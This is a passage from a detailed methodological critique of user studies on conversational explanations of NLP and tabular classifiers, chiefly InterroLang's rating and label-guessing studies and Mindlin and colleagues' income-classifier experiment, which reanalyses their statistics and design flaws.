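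The percentages are also given to two decimals, which overstates their precision. Every student counts equally in the averages, however many votes they cast, so one student who dislikes everything can lower an operation's average by ten points, or by more if some of the others never tried that operation. Rationales lead attributions by 20 points on helpfulness, which amounts to about two students out of ten. A couple of unusual raters are much less likely to explain the 60-point gap between the description of the data and counterfactual examples.

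The counterfactual result probably reflects the tool more than the type of explanation. Polyjuice often failed to find any edit that changed the label, and its output was sometimes barely readable. For item 42, it changed the question to "is there an interstate that connect coast by coast", renamed US 20 "US 2000" and turned an east–west highway into an "end - - west" one, among other edits. With so many changes, a reader cannot tell which mattered. A careful human editor might have scored much better. Researchers are still working on how to produce valid counterfactual examples automatically, and *iFlip* (Yilong Wang, Qianli Wang and Feldhus, 2026) proposes a method that improves them through repeated feedback.

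### Were the whole conversations a success?

After finishing all three tasks, the students rated each conversation as a whole. They gave scores from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to statements that the dialogue was helpful, satisfying and fluent, and that its responses seemed correct.

| Average score | BoolQ | OLID | DailyDialog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Correct | 3.6 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
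| Fluent | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Satisfying | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The 12 averages in this table have a mean of 3.1, just above the scale's midpoint of 3, so Feldhus and colleagues are generous in saying that the table "solidifies the overall positive impressions". Helpfulness was rated highest, at 3.3 to 3.5, but a group would average 3.5 if half of it agreed that the dialogue was helpful and the other half had no opinion. On satisfaction, none of the three tasks averaged above 3.1, and BoolQ averaged 2.5, which is a negative rating.

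With ten raters, even the 3.5 may not differ from the neutral score of 3. The paper gives no measure of spread, but if individual scores had a standard deviation of 1 point, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 points. The interval around 3.5 would exclude 3 only if the students' scores had a standard deviation below 0.7. All three tasks scored above 3 on helpfulness, which is mildly encouraging, but the same ten people rated all three. They also worked for the institute that built the system, which is unlikely to have made them harsher.

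Feldhus and colleagues suggest that satisfaction was low because replies contained too much information at once or were hard to understand. They add that they cannot use their ratings to separate poor presentation from poor explanations or wrong parses.

Users did not rate a one-off explanation or a static report of the same classifiers for comparison, so a 3.5 for the dialogue could be higher or lower than either would have received.

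### What "correct" could mean

The students could not look inside the classifiers, so it is unclear what they were judging when they voted on correctness. They could have judged the reply that listed "disco", "##nu", "that", "##nti" and a hyphen in different ways. One student might call it correct because the system understood the question and showed attributions for the right item. Another might call it incorrect because fragments of "discontinuity" are an absurd reason for an answer about interstates. A third might vote only on whether the classifier's answer about the interstate was right. None of them would be judging faithfulness, which is whether the classifier really relied on those fragments. Checking that would require further tests on the classifier, such as removing the word and seeing how much its confidence changes.

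A faithful explanation can also look wrong to users. If the classifier does rely on stray fragments, an attribution that shows this is accurate, and users who vote against it are rejecting useful information. Rationales are much less likely to look wrong, because Dolly writes sensible prose without access to the classifier's reasoning. So although users rated rationales correct more often than attributions (62% against 56%), this does not suggest that rationales described the models more accurately.

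The students can't have judged replies on faithfulness alone. When a user asks to see an item, the system prints the stored text and explains nothing, yet students rated these replies correct in only 52.94% of votes. The text itself can hardly be wrong, so most likely some students had asked for something else and the parser misread the request, or they found the display confusing. The description of the data is also stored text, and students rated it correct in 89.66% of votes, perhaps because asking for it involves no item number that the parser could get wrong.

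The whole-dialogue scores are also hard to interpret. Students gave BoolQ the highest correctness score, 3.6, and OLID the lowest, 2.9, although the OLID classifier is right more often than the BoolQ classifier. Parsing accuracy does not clearly explain the difference either, because the adapter parser was most accurate on OLID and GPT-Neo was most accurate on BoolQ.

Some errors would escape almost any rater. In the sample conversation, the reply about the adversarial attack gives the classifier's original answer on item 42 as true, with 98.965% confidence. The reply about the counterfactual example gives the original answer as false, and the edited text's answer as true. The two tools may have passed the text to the classifier in different forms, but a user can't know this. Each reply looks fine by itself, so a student who voted on them one at a time would have to remember the first to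 notice the conflict, and by then could no longer change the earlier vote. This is a very serious error for someone trying to learn how the classifier behaves, because the replies disagree about its output.

A better questionnaire would split correctness into separate questions. Users can say whether the reply answered their question and whether it made sense to them. Researchers can check the parse against the correct command and test the explanation's faithfulness by experimenting on the classifier. Asking users about faithfulness would mostly measure how convincing the explanations sound.

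### Why the students liked facts about the model

Feldhus and colleagues say that raters preferred "global explanations and analyses", meaning information about the whole model or dataset. They rank metadata first, followed by common mistakes and performance figures. The votes only partly support this. Metadata here includes datasheets, which describe the data, and model cards, which describe the model and its intended use. Datasheets were the most popular reply, but fewer than half the votes for model cards were positive on helpfulness. Attributions for the whole dataset did no better than 50%, and the classifier's confidence in its label for a single text came third in the table.

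Readers can use the popular replies without further interpretation. For BoolQ, the system reports that the classifier was wrong on 912 of 3,270 questions, an error rate of 27.9%, which agrees with the 72.11% accuracy given elsewhere in the sample conversation. This is easy to understand, as is a confidence of 99% or a rationale. By contrast, when the user asks which features matter most across all the data, the reply is a list that includes "hypothetical", "metaphor", "shepard", "##utable" and "scout". Like the error rate, the list describes the whole model, but it is hard to know how to use it.

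General facts have an advantage over explanations of single cases because they also apply to the next text. The error rate applies to all the questions in BoolQ, and the summary of mistakes can include a table showing which label the classifier wrongly gives more often. A user who learns that it predicts "true" too often can use this on any question. An explanation that lists fragments of the word "discontinuity" doesn't help with a paragraph that lacks the word. The word list from Arora and colleagues also carried over to new reviews, though only for flipping labels, not for predicting them.

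The study's setup probably also favoured general facts. The students were using the three classifiers for the first time and were told only to explore the system and rate it, so they would naturally want to know what the data looks like and how good the model is. They had no particular reason to care why the model answered true or false on a single item, and no task that an explanation of that answer could help with. People who had to guess the model's label might rate feature attributions more favourably.

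## InterroLang: predicting the hidden label during a dialogue

In InterroLang's other user study, where participants had to guess a hidden label, they rated feature attributions helpful in 82.86% of uses, compared with 42.25% of votes in the ratings study. The guessing study is also the source of Feldhus and colleagues' claim, in their abstract, that users "could more reliably predict the model outcome" from a dialogue than from one-off explanations.

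### How the test worked

Four authors of the paper and two students from the ratings study took part. Each received nine randomly chosen items, three from each dataset, for a total of 54. No two people had the same item, because they entered their guesses in a shared spreadsheet and might have seen each other's.

For each item, the participant read the text without the classifier's label and then did the following.

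1. They shuffled a list of six requests: word attributions, sentence attributions (which score whole sentences instead of single words), a free-text rationale, a counterfactual example, an adversarial example and similar training examples.
2. They typed the first request into the chat. If the system ran the wrong operation, they ignored the reply and tried again.
3. They either guessed the label or went on to the next request on the list, up to all six.
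4. After guessing, they marked each kind of explanation as helpful, not helpful or unused.

Suppose the shuffled list for the tweet about the woman in the news began with an adversarial example, similar training examples and a rationale. A participant might learn nothing from the adversarial example, feel fairly sure after seeing similar tweets, and guess "offensive" after reading the rationale.

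Participants decided when to stop but not what to ask, because the instructions required them to follow the shuffled order. Someone who wondered whether "liar" mattered could not ask what the label would be without that word. The study therefore did not test the main argument for dialogue, which is that people can ask about whatever puzzles them. The procedure was more like reading a static report one explanation at a time.

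### Three scores for each explanation

Feldhus and colleagues calculated three scores for each type of explanation. Let $R$ be the set of times that participants used and rated that type. For each use $i$ in $R$, $g_i$ is the participant's guess, $\hat{y}_i$ is the classifier's output, and $r_i$ is 1 if the participant found the explanation helpful and −1 if not.

$$\text{simulation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \mathbb{1}[g_i = \hat{y}_i]$$

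$$\text{accuracy when helpful} = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \mathbb{1}[g_i = \hat{y}_i]\,\mathbb{1}[r_i = 1]}{\sum_{i \in R} \mathbb{1}[r_i = 1]}$$

$$\text{helpfulness ratio} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} \mathbb{1}[r_i = 1]$$

The paper prints the second formula with the denominator inside the sum, which would divide by zero for every unhelpful explanation. Feldhus and colleagues presumably used the version above, which fits their percentages.

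| Explanation | Simulation accuracy | Helpfulness ratio | Accuracy when helpful | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 94.74% | 68.42% | 100.00% | 3.70 |
| Word attributions | 91.43% | 82.86% | 93.10% | 3.85 |
| Sentence attributions | 90.00% | 60.00% | 94.44% | 3.84 |
| Similar training examples | 88.46% | 61.54% | 87.50% | 4.00 |
| Counterfactual example | 85.00% | 25.00% | 80.00% | 4.14 |
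| Adversarial example | 84.00% | 56.00% | 85.71% | 4.00 |

Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rationales helped users most and that counterfactual and adversarial examples helped least. In *Exploring NLP Models and Datasets through Dialogue-based Explanations*, the slides for a talk on the system, Feldhus, Wang and colleagues rank feature attribution first and rationales second. Both rankings are possible because rationales have the highest accuracy and word attributions have the highest helpfulness ratio.

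### How many guesses the percentages represent

The paper does not report the number of uses behind each percentage, but the three percentages for each type narrow down the possible counts. Participants could use each type at most once per item, so no type has more than 54 uses. For word attributions, 35 is the only number of uses that fits the percentages, with 32 correct guesses and 29 helpful ratings. The table below gives the smallest counts that fit for each type. The 95% intervals are exact binomial intervals calculated from these inferred counts.

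| Explanation | Correct guesses / uses | 95% interval for accuracy | Helpful / uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text rationale | 18/19 | 74–100% | 13/19 |
| Word attributions | 32/35 | 77–98% | 29/35 |
| Sentence attributions | 27/30 | 73–98% | 18/30 |
| Similar training examples | 23/26 | 70–98% | 16/26 |
| Counterfactual example | 17/20 | 62–97% | 5/20 |
| Adversarial example | 21/25 | 64–95% | 14/25 |

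For four of the types, doubling the counts would give the same percentages (36 out of 38 for rationales, for example). But Feldhus and colleagues collected only 188 turns in this study, so if every use took at least one turn, only one of the four counts could be doubled.

The counts in the table add up to 155 uses, 33 fewer than the number of turns. Many of those 33 turns were probably requests that the system misunderstood, since they make up 18% of all turns and the best parser misread between 16% and 21% of users' questions.

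The intervals overlap too much to rank the explanations by accuracy. The largest gap is between rationales, with one wrong guess in 19 uses, and adversarial examples, with four in 25. If the two types were equally good, a gap at least this unlikely would appear about 37% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. For rationales and counterfactual examples, the figure is about 60%. A study would need about 140 independent uses of each type to reliably distinguish a true accuracy of 95% from one of 85%.

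Participants did rate the explanation types differently, finding word attributions helpful in 29 of 35 uses and counterfactual examples in only 5 of 20. A gap this large would very rarely occur by chance (p < 0.001 if the ratings are independent). Polyjuice's counterfactual examples came last, as they had in the ratings study. Attributions were rated higher than in that study, which fits the idea that people value them more when they have a label to predict, but most of the raters had also changed, from students to people who had built the system.

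### Why the scores are hard to separate

Each guess counts once for every explanation the participant saw before making it. In the tweet example, a correct guess would count as a success for the adversarial example, the similar tweets and the rationale, even though the participant learned nothing from the adversarial example. The 155 uses come from 54 guesses, so the average guess appears in the table almost three times.

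This pulls all the scores towards the overall average, which is 138 correct out of 155, or 89%. It also explains how counterfactual examples could have 85% accuracy when participants found only a quarter of them helpful. In 13 of the 15 uses they rated unhelpful, participants still guessed correctly, most likely because of something else they had read.

Because the explanations were shown in random order, Feldhus and colleagues could have made a fairer comparison by grouping the items by their first explanation and comparing how often the final guess was right. That would leave about nine items per explanation type, far too few for a clear result, but a larger study could use the same method.

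The repeated counting also makes it unclear how many of the 54 guesses were correct. The table contains 17 uses of an explanation that ended in a wrong guess. They could come from 17 different guesses, each made after a single explanation, or from as few as four, since adversarial examples alone account for four of these uses. The participants' actual accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 69% to 93%. If wrong guesses followed about as many explanations as right ones, six were wrong, which also gives an accuracy of 89%.

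The average number of turns has a similar problem. Dividing 188 turns by 54 items gives about 3.5 turns per item, yet every average in the paper's table is at least 3.70. This is probably because a long dialogue uses more types of explanation and so counts toward more of the averages. For example, if one participant stopped after one explanation and another went through all six, their dialogues would average 3.5 turns. But counting each dialogue's length once for every explanation in it gives an average of (1 + 6 × 6) / 7, or about 5.3.

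The turn averages also don't quite match the number of uses. An average of 3.85 turns is impossible for 35 uses of word attributions, because 134 turns would give 3.83 and 135 would give 3.86. Feldhus and colleagues may have calculated these averages from a slightly different set of cases. Differences of a few tenths of a turn between explanation types are not worth interpreting.

The paper also reports that some explanations "induced false trust" and led users to the wrong label. The inferred counts include eight uses in which a participant rated an explanation helpful but guessed wrong. Those eight could come from as few as two guesses, since a participant may have read four explanations before guessing, and any or none of the four may have been misleading. Participants guessed correctly in 92% of the uses they found helpful and 85% of those they did not, a difference that could easily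 be due to chance.

### Did people predict better than they would have from one explanation?

Participants rarely stopped after one reply. Feldhus and colleagues found "very few cases where one operation was sufficient" and conclude that users often need several explanations to predict accurately. But participants chose when to guess, so this doesn't show how accurate they would have been if they had guessed earlier.

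A participant might be 85% sure, after one rationale, that the classifier labelled the tweet offensive. Another explanation takes only a few seconds, and the instructions invite anyone who doesn't feel comfortable to continue, so the participant might read two more before guessing "offensive". This would count as a correct prediction after a three-turn dialogue, even though the last two turns didn't change the guess. Four of the six participants had also built the system and may have been curious about its next response.

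To test the claim, Feldhus and colleagues needed a group that saw only one explanation, and ideally another that saw none, but they had neither. They could also have asked the same participants to write down a guess before the first reply and after each one, to show how accuracy changed with each explanation. With 54 items, however, even a sizeable gain might have been hard to distinguish from chance. If later explanations corrected seven wrong guesses and changed two right ones to wrong, accuracy would rise by nine points, but a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur about 18% of the time if the explanations made no difference.

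The published figures don't show that longer dialogues led to better predictions. Predictions were most accurate with rationales, which appeared in the shortest dialogues on average, and least accurate with counterfactual and adversarial examples, which appeared in longer ones. This doesn't mean that extra turns do harm, because people probably asked for more explanations when an item was difficult. For the same reason, simply comparing short dialogues with long ones would not show whether extra turns help.

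The paper states the result with varying confidence. Its introduction claims "first evidence" for how explanation types can work together in a dialogue, which is reasonable for such a small study. The conclusion makes the stronger claim that one-off explanations are usually not sufficient. The abstract directly compares accuracy, although the study had no data for that comparison.

The study still has strengths. Participants worked on three different tasks, with items they had not seen before and a system that actually had to parse their requests. They could also check one kind of explanation against another, which a person with only one explanation cannot do. The study also showed that people kept asking for more explanations, whereas the interviews by Lakkaraju and colleagues recorded only what practitioners said they wanted. If people are rarely satisfied with one explanation, a system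 that offers only one will frustrate them, whether or not they could have predicted the label from it.

### What participants could have scored without explanations

The 89% score is hard to compare with the 55 to 65% common in the more careful tests of one-off explanations. Those tests balanced the classifier's correct and incorrect outputs or used a task that people find hard, and most hid the explanation of the item that people had to predict. Here participants saw items drawn at random from the datasets and read explanations of the same item whose label they were guessing.

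Someone who always gave the correct answer would match the classifier about 72% of the time on BoolQ and 81% on OLID. If accuracy on DailyDialog was close to that classifier's F1 score of 68.7%, the average over the three tasks would be about 74%. With only 54 items, the match rate could have fallen anywhere between about 62% and 86% by chance.

If participants really matched the classifiers 89% of the time, they probably did better than they would have by always choosing the correct label. At 74% accuracy, the classifiers would have made about 14 mistakes on the 54 items. Participants who made only six wrong guesses must have predicted at least eight of those mistakes. This is the best evidence in the study that people learned about the classifiers and not just about the texts.

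The authors may have had some of this information already. They had chosen the classifiers and written the sample questions, and they made 36 of the 54 guesses. Someone who knows that a classifier predicts "true" too often, or overreacts to certain insults, can guess better without any explanation. The two students had also spent time with the three classifiers during the ratings study, when they could ask about common mistakes. Testing new users, or having the same six people guess without explanations, would have shown how much this prior knowledge mattered.

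### Explanations that may have contained the label

Some of the explanations may also have revealed the label to participants. The language model that writes the rationales treats the classifier's label as correct. If the classifier mistakenly labels an insulting tweet "not offensive", the language model has to write a rationale for why the tweet is not offensive. A participant who reads that rationale can predict the mistake without learning why the classifier made it.

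The body-shaming rationale for the sample tweet and the question that prompts it, "why is this text hateful?", both reveal the label. Other rationales may be less obvious, and Dolly may sometimes have ignored the label or written something vague. Still, guesses were most accurate after rationales, and all 13 guesses that followed a helpful rationale were correct. Leakage would produce this pattern, but good explanations or luck could too.

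*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) leaves written rationales out of its test because they could leak the label. It estimates how useful explanations are by training a second model to predict the first model's outputs, and at test time it gives the second model only explanations made from parts of the input. Feldhus and colleagues could have checked for leakage by showing the rationales alone to people who had not read the texts. If those people could name the label nearly every time, we could learn little about the classifier from the 18 correct guesses out of 19.

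Counterfactual and adversarial examples could leak the label even more directly. In the sample conversation about interstates, both replies include the classifier's original answer. The paper, including the printed instructions, does not specify whether the system hid these labels in the guessing study. The results suggest that it did, at least most of the time, because accuracy was lowest for these two types, and people who could read the answer should almost always have been right.

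Their low scores may have another cause. The two replies about interstates disagree on that answer, so if participants saw labels like these, some would have been wrong, and anyone who trusted those would have guessed wrong too. When Polyjuice found no edit that changed the label, no label could have leaked this way.

Word attributions are less open to this objection. In the sample conversation, they are a list of word fragments with no label attached, and a participant could not infer an answer about interstates from fragments such as "disco" and a hyphen. For offensive tweets, the highlighted insults are a stronger hint, but the participant can already see those words in the tweet. The 32 correct guesses out of 35 are therefore somewhat better evidence than the results for rationales, although many of those guesses probably came after a rationale too.

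### The group's later systems

The group did not repeat the test in the two projects that followed most directly. One was *LLMCheckup*, which does everything with a single language model. It includes tutorials for users with different levels of experience and accepts users' own texts, both of which might help someone investigate a model. Wang and colleagues demonstrated it on checking claims about COVID-19 and on commonsense questions, but they left a user study to future work.

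Wang and colleagues tested the parts of the system instead. To parse a request, the language model first picks an operation from a simplified list, then sees a few examples of that operation and fills in details such as the item number. On 119 test questions, the largest model reached 88.24% accuracy with this method, compared with 67.23% with an older method that forces the output to follow a fixed grammar. They also measured how often the models could rewrite a text without changing its label. The largest did so every time, while two smaller ones did so for only half of the commonsense questions.

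These improvements would make a new guessing study easier to run, because participants would have to repeat fewer requests, but the main problems would remain. A rationale in *LLMCheckup* still justifies an output the model has already given, so it could reveal the label as before. A comparison with one-off explanations would still need participants who saw only one explanation.

*CoXQL* also focused on parsing. It provided a collection of questions and added a check that the parser's output fits a valid template. It can test whether a system parses a user's request correctly, but not whether the reply helps the user predict the explained model's output.

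### How later papers describe the result

The claim became stronger as the group repeated it. The talk slides say the guessing study shows that multi-turn explanations "are necessary", although participants could guess after one reply and a few apparently did. *LLMCheckup* then describes a "consensus within the research community" that conversations are more effective than one-off explanations for understanding a model, citing three works. The InterroLang paper made no such comparison, and nobody in the interview study by Lakkaraju and colleagues used a dialogue system or predicted anything. Most of the support would therefore have to come from the third work, a set of user studies by another group.

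Feldhus (2024) did not repeat the claim about prediction when he looked back at the field. He listed InterroLang among the representative systems and criticized them for taking too little account of context. That criticism also applies to the guessing study, where a shuffled list determined what came next, regardless of what the participant had understood so far.

More recent papers tend to cite InterroLang as a system rather than for its results. *Explanation Navigator* cites it as a tool for conversational explanations of language models and adds that researchers have paid less attention to whether users misunderstand the explanations they get. *SimXAI* (2026) includes InterroLang in an example exchange, but its own user study compares a new system with TalkToModel.

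InterroLang's guessing study scored people's predictions against the classifiers' actual outputs. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) overlook this in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* when they say that the InterroLang paper relies on qualitative evaluations. But they are right that the field lacked comparable, objective evidence on whether dialogue improves understanding. In a controlled study using a tabular model of income, they compared choosing questions with reading a static report.

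## Choosing questions against reading a full report: an experiment with an income classifier

Unlike the InterroLang study, the experiment by Mindlin and colleagues had a comparison group, although its classifier used tabular data rather than text. One group clicked on the questions it wanted answered, and the other read all the answers at once. Both groups then predicted the classifier's output, and the group that had chosen its questions did better.

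### Seven questions about a person's income

The model being explained was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used census records from the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Mindlin and colleagues kept only some of the attributes, such as age, occupation and investment outcome, and most of these had a few named categories instead of numbers. On new records, the classifier gave a randomly chosen high earner a higher score than a randomly chosen low earner about 90% of the time.

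Participants could get answers to seven kinds of question.

| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which attributes matter most for this person? | LIME | The top three attributes |
| Which matter least? | LIME | The least important attributes |
| How strongly does each attribute count? | LIME | A chart of all the contributions |
| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | DiCE, which generates counterfactual examples | Scenarios such as the same person in another occupation |
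| How much could change without switching it? | Anchor | Conditions that keep the prediction the same |
| What if one attribute changed and the rest stayed the same? | Ceteris paribus ("all else equal") | The values that would switch the prediction |
| How are an attribute's values distributed in the data? | Summary statistics | For age, a range of 17 to 90 and a mean of 38.42 |

The dialogue group saw the questions in a panel beside a chat window. Clicking a question added it and its answer to the chat. The static group saw all the answers on one page, grouped by topic and in the same order as the questions in the panel. The dialogue group therefore had no extra information, and saw less than the static group unless they clicked every question.

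Mindlin and colleagues had users choose questions from a fixed menu rather than type them. With a menu, the system always runs the operation the user wanted, whereas a parser like TalkToModel's would have needed about 40,000 phrases for a new dataset.

### Testing people before, during and after

The experiment had three phases.

1. In the initial test, participants used their general knowledge to judge whether each of ten people earned more than $50,000. They saw no model outputs or explanations.
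2. In the learning phase, they worked through ten pairs of people. For the first person in each pair, they made a prediction, saw the classifier's prediction, and then asked questions or read the report. The second person was a slightly altered version of the first, with the changes highlighted, and participants had to predict the classifier's output again.
3. In the final test, they returned to the ten people from the initial test and predicted what the classifier would say about each, without seeing its outputs or any explanations.

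Before the final test, participants also rated their own understanding, named the questions they preferred and learned how many of their predictions about the ten altered people were correct.

The final test included no explanations, so label leakage could not raise the scores. Both groups had to guess before each explanation, so the effort of guessing was the same for everyone, but the dialogue group also had to decide what to ask.

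Participants did not have to generalise very far in the final test. Mindlin and colleagues created the profiles in the learning phase by changing a few attributes of the ten in the tests, so participants had already seen the classifier's output for somebody similar. Half of the ten had high incomes and half had low ones, so participants could not score well by always giving the same answer. But unlike Hase and Bansal, they did not balance the items by whether the model was right. This makes the absolute scores hard to interpret, though general knowledge about incomes should have helped both groups equally.

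The initial test is also an imperfect baseline for each participant, because the published paper scores it against people's actual incomes, while in the final test participants predict the classifier's output. If the classifier was wrong about one of the ten people, the right answer for that person changed between the two tests. The change in a participant's score is therefore not exactly a gain in simulation accuracy, and comparing the groups' final test scores is more informative.

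### Nearly half the recruits left out

Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and analysed data from 107, with 54 in the static group and 53 in the dialogue group. These 107 were members of the public aged 19 to 70, and 97 of them rated their knowledge of machine-learning applications as moderate or lower. Anyone who scored in the top 10% on the final test earned a bonus.

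The analysis excluded participants who did not finish, failed all the checks that they had read the instructions, or finished implausibly fast (more than two standard deviations below the average time). It also excluded those who justified an answer in the final test by citing "work-life balance", a random attribute that Mindlin and colleagues had added as a trap and that the explanations always ranked as least important.

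The first three rules are standard, but the work-life balance rule may have biased the comparison because it depends on what people learned during the experiment. The static report showed every reader that work-life balance didn't matter. A dialogue user who never asked which attributes were important might not have learned this. The rule could therefore have excluded more weak learners from the dialogue group and raised that group's average.

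The papers do not report how many people each rule removed from each group. The final groups are almost equal in size, which is reassuring if they also started out equal, but people may have left each group for different reasons. In an extreme case, the rule might have removed only ten dialogue users, all of whom would have scored below everyone in the static group, and no comparable static readers. Putting those ten back would remove most of the difference between the groups. The best check would be to repeat the analysis with everyone who completed the final test.

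### How large the difference was

Some people's incomes are harder to predict than others', so Mindlin and colleagues did not simply count correct answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each person together. In the simplest version, which they used, the chance of a correct answer is:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

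Here $\theta$ is the person's ability and $b$ is the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the person has a 50% chance of being right. When ability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%. If everyone answers the same ten questions, this version assigns the same ability to people with the same number of correct answers, whichever questions they got right. The method would then rank people in nearly the same order as a simple count of correct answers.

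The groups did not clearly differ in the initial test, but the dialogue group scored higher in the final test. The preprint by Mindlin and colleagues gives U = 1002.99 and p = 0.004 for the final test, while the published version gives U = 998 and the same p-value.

U comes from the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every member of one group with every member of the other. There are 54 × 53 = 2,862 such pairs, and here U is the number in which the static reader had the higher score, with ties counting as half. The dialogue user was therefore ahead in the remaining share:

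$$1 - \frac{1002.99}{2862} \approx 0.65$$

If we picked one person at random from each group, the dialogue user would have about a 65% chance of scoring higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 75%. If the method made no difference, the chance would be 50%. Mindlin and colleagues do not report these percentages, which are calculated from U and the group sizes.

The researchers also don't report how many more correct predictions the dialogue group made. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 2 correct answers, a 65% chance would correspond to about one more correct answer out of ten. That would be a useful gain, but the conversion is rough. Without each group's average score, we can't tell whether either group predicted the classifier's output well.

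The reported p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether dialogue is better. A normal approximation with these group sizes gives p = 0.004 for a one-sided test and about 0.008 for the usual two-sided test. The published p-value for the initial scores, 0.39, also appears to be one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about 0.78. A one-sided test is defensible if researchers commit to a direction in advance, but the papers do not mention such a commitment.

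Mindlin and colleagues tested at least three other outcomes, but the result remains significant at the 5% level after correcting for this, since multiplying the p-value of 0.008 by four gives about 0.03. Randomness in their scoring doesn't change the conclusion either. They fitted the item response model 100 times, and in the preprint the test statistic U had a standard deviation of 34.52 across those runs. A run two standard deviations less favourable to dialogue would still have a two-sided p-value of about 0.025. The exclusions are a bigger concern than these statistical issues.

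### Better predictions without feeling better informed

The groups did not clearly differ in their predictions during the learning phase, how well they thought they understood the classifier, or their confidence in their final answers. With about 54 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect about as large as the one in the final test, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

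If learning scores really were equal, dialogue users' advantage may have come from what they remembered. During the learning phase, participants predicted the output for an altered version of a person right after studying the original, so those with the static report could rely on what they had just read. By the final test, both groups had seen explanations for ten people and had to recall what seemed generally true of the classifier.

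The learning items may also have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups. The paper says that the altered person was likely to get the same prediction, but also that the changes were balanced between those that switched the prediction and those that did not. If most of the altered people kept the same prediction, participants could have done well by repeating the answer they had just seen.

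The dialogue group made better predictions, but its ratings of its own understanding did not reflect this. If Mindlin and colleagues had only asked people how well they understood the classifier, as many studies of dialogue systems do, they would have concluded that clicking on questions made no difference.

### Why choosing might help

Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people process explanations more deeply when they have to decide what to ask. To choose a question, participants had to think about what they didn't yet know about the classifier, so they had an obvious use for the answer. Participants given the full report could look through it all without looking for anything in particular.

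The preprint offers some support for this. Static readers often kept their original predictions in the final test, and their initial and final scores were moderately correlated (r = 0.43). Mindlin and colleagues found no significant correlation in the dialogue group. Static readers may have held on to their own ideas about who earns a high income instead of learning how the classifier predicts it. But the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed, and the published version leaves out the correlation result.

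The preprint also suggests that the static report may have overwhelmed people by showing everything at once. The report covered seven kinds of question, two of which could apply to any attribute, and participants had to read a new report for each of ten people. On census records, Hase and Bansal's page of four explanations also did no better than LIME alone. If overload was the problem, a shorter report might have worked as well as a dialogue.

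Dialogue users in this experiment both chose their explanations and saw them one at a time. To separate the effects of choice and pacing, researchers could add a third group whose members each see the explanations that one dialogue user chose, in the same order and at the same pace. If this group did as well as the dialogue users, the benefit would come from shorter, paced explanations. If it did worse, people would seem to learn more when they choose for themselves.

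Some of the dialogue users' advantage may also have come from spending more time on each person. Participants took a median of 26 minutes, but the papers do not give separate figures for the two groups. Mindlin and colleagues cite an earlier study, co-written by one of them, in which interactive explanations improved understanding but took longer and left people less satisfied.

### What the best and worst learners asked

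To see which questions might help, Mindlin and colleagues compared the most and least successful members of the dialogue group. In the preprint, these were 15 people whose scores had risen by at least three and 15 whose scores had stayed the same or fallen. So at least 15 of the 53 dialogue users did not improve by this measure.

The participants who improved most asked more questions. They more often asked what would happen if a single attribute changed, and were somewhat more likely to ask how an attribute's values were distributed. They typically started by asking which attributes mattered most, then explored individual attributes. For example, a user might learn that investment outcome was the most important attribute for a person, then ask what the classifier would predict if that person had made a large investment gain. The participants who improved least more often started by asking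 what would happen if a single attribute changed, and they stopped sooner.

This order makes sense, because it is hard to know which attribute to change before learning which ones matter. Mindlin and colleagues note that it also matches earlier advice to start with an overview and then look into the details. But we cannot tell from their data whether the order caused the improvement, because participants chose which questions to ask first. People who were more interested in the task, or better at reasoning about it, might have asked more questions and started with which attributes matter, but would have predicted better in any order. Even if asking questions did help, the benefit could have come from the number of questions rather than their order.

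Sorting people by improvement is also a problem because it favors those with low initial scores. Someone who got eight of the ten predictions right in the initial test could improve by at most two, while someone who got only four because of a few unlucky guesses could easily improve by three. The 15 people who improved least may therefore include some who already predicted well and had less reason to ask questions.

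The published version avoids this by sorting people by their final scores, and reports much the same pattern of questions. It describes the groups as the top and bottom 15%, but also says that each had 15 people, which is 28% of 53, so "15%" is most likely a mistake for 15 people. Sorting by final score may, however, separate people who knew more from the start instead of those who learned more.

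The two versions also differ on whether asking particular questions correlated with better understanding. The preprint reports no significant correlation. The published version groups the single-attribute and distribution questions together and reports a fairly strong correlation with understanding (r = 0.51). If this covers all 53 dialogue users, it would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the difference between the versions suggests that the correlation depends on how one groups the questions or calculates the scores.

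Both the best and the worst learners rated the single-attribute question the least useful, even though the best learners asked it often. If that question helps people predict the classifier's output, designers who removed the explanations users liked least would lose one of the most valuable. An experiment could test whether it helps by randomly assigning people to start with the overview, start with a single attribute or choose freely.

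### From clicking to typing, and from tables to text

Mindlin and colleagues' participants chose from a menu of seven kinds of question, which showed them what they could learn about the classifier. People who type their own questions may never ask the most useful one if they don't know that the system can answer it. Parsing errors like InterroLang's could also reduce the benefit. But people who type can ask about things that no menu covers. The evidence for typed chat is less encouraging so far, as *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* found no significant difference between free conversation and a fixed set of questions and answers.

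Applying what one case teaches to the next is also harder with text, and Mindlin and colleagues ran into a similar problem even with tabular data. Before their main experiment, they tried the task on 80 computer science students, using diabetes records with medical terms and purely numerical attributes. The students struggled to remember the numerical thresholds, which varied from patient to patient, and some searched online for the medical terms or guessed. The test cases, chosen at random, were also too different from the training cases for the students to apply what they had learned. Mindlin and colleagues then switched to the income data and used test cases that closely resembled the training ones. Their positive result therefore comes from a task they had made easier to learn. Making the task easier in this way would be harder with text, because two tweets can have the same label but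 no important words in common.

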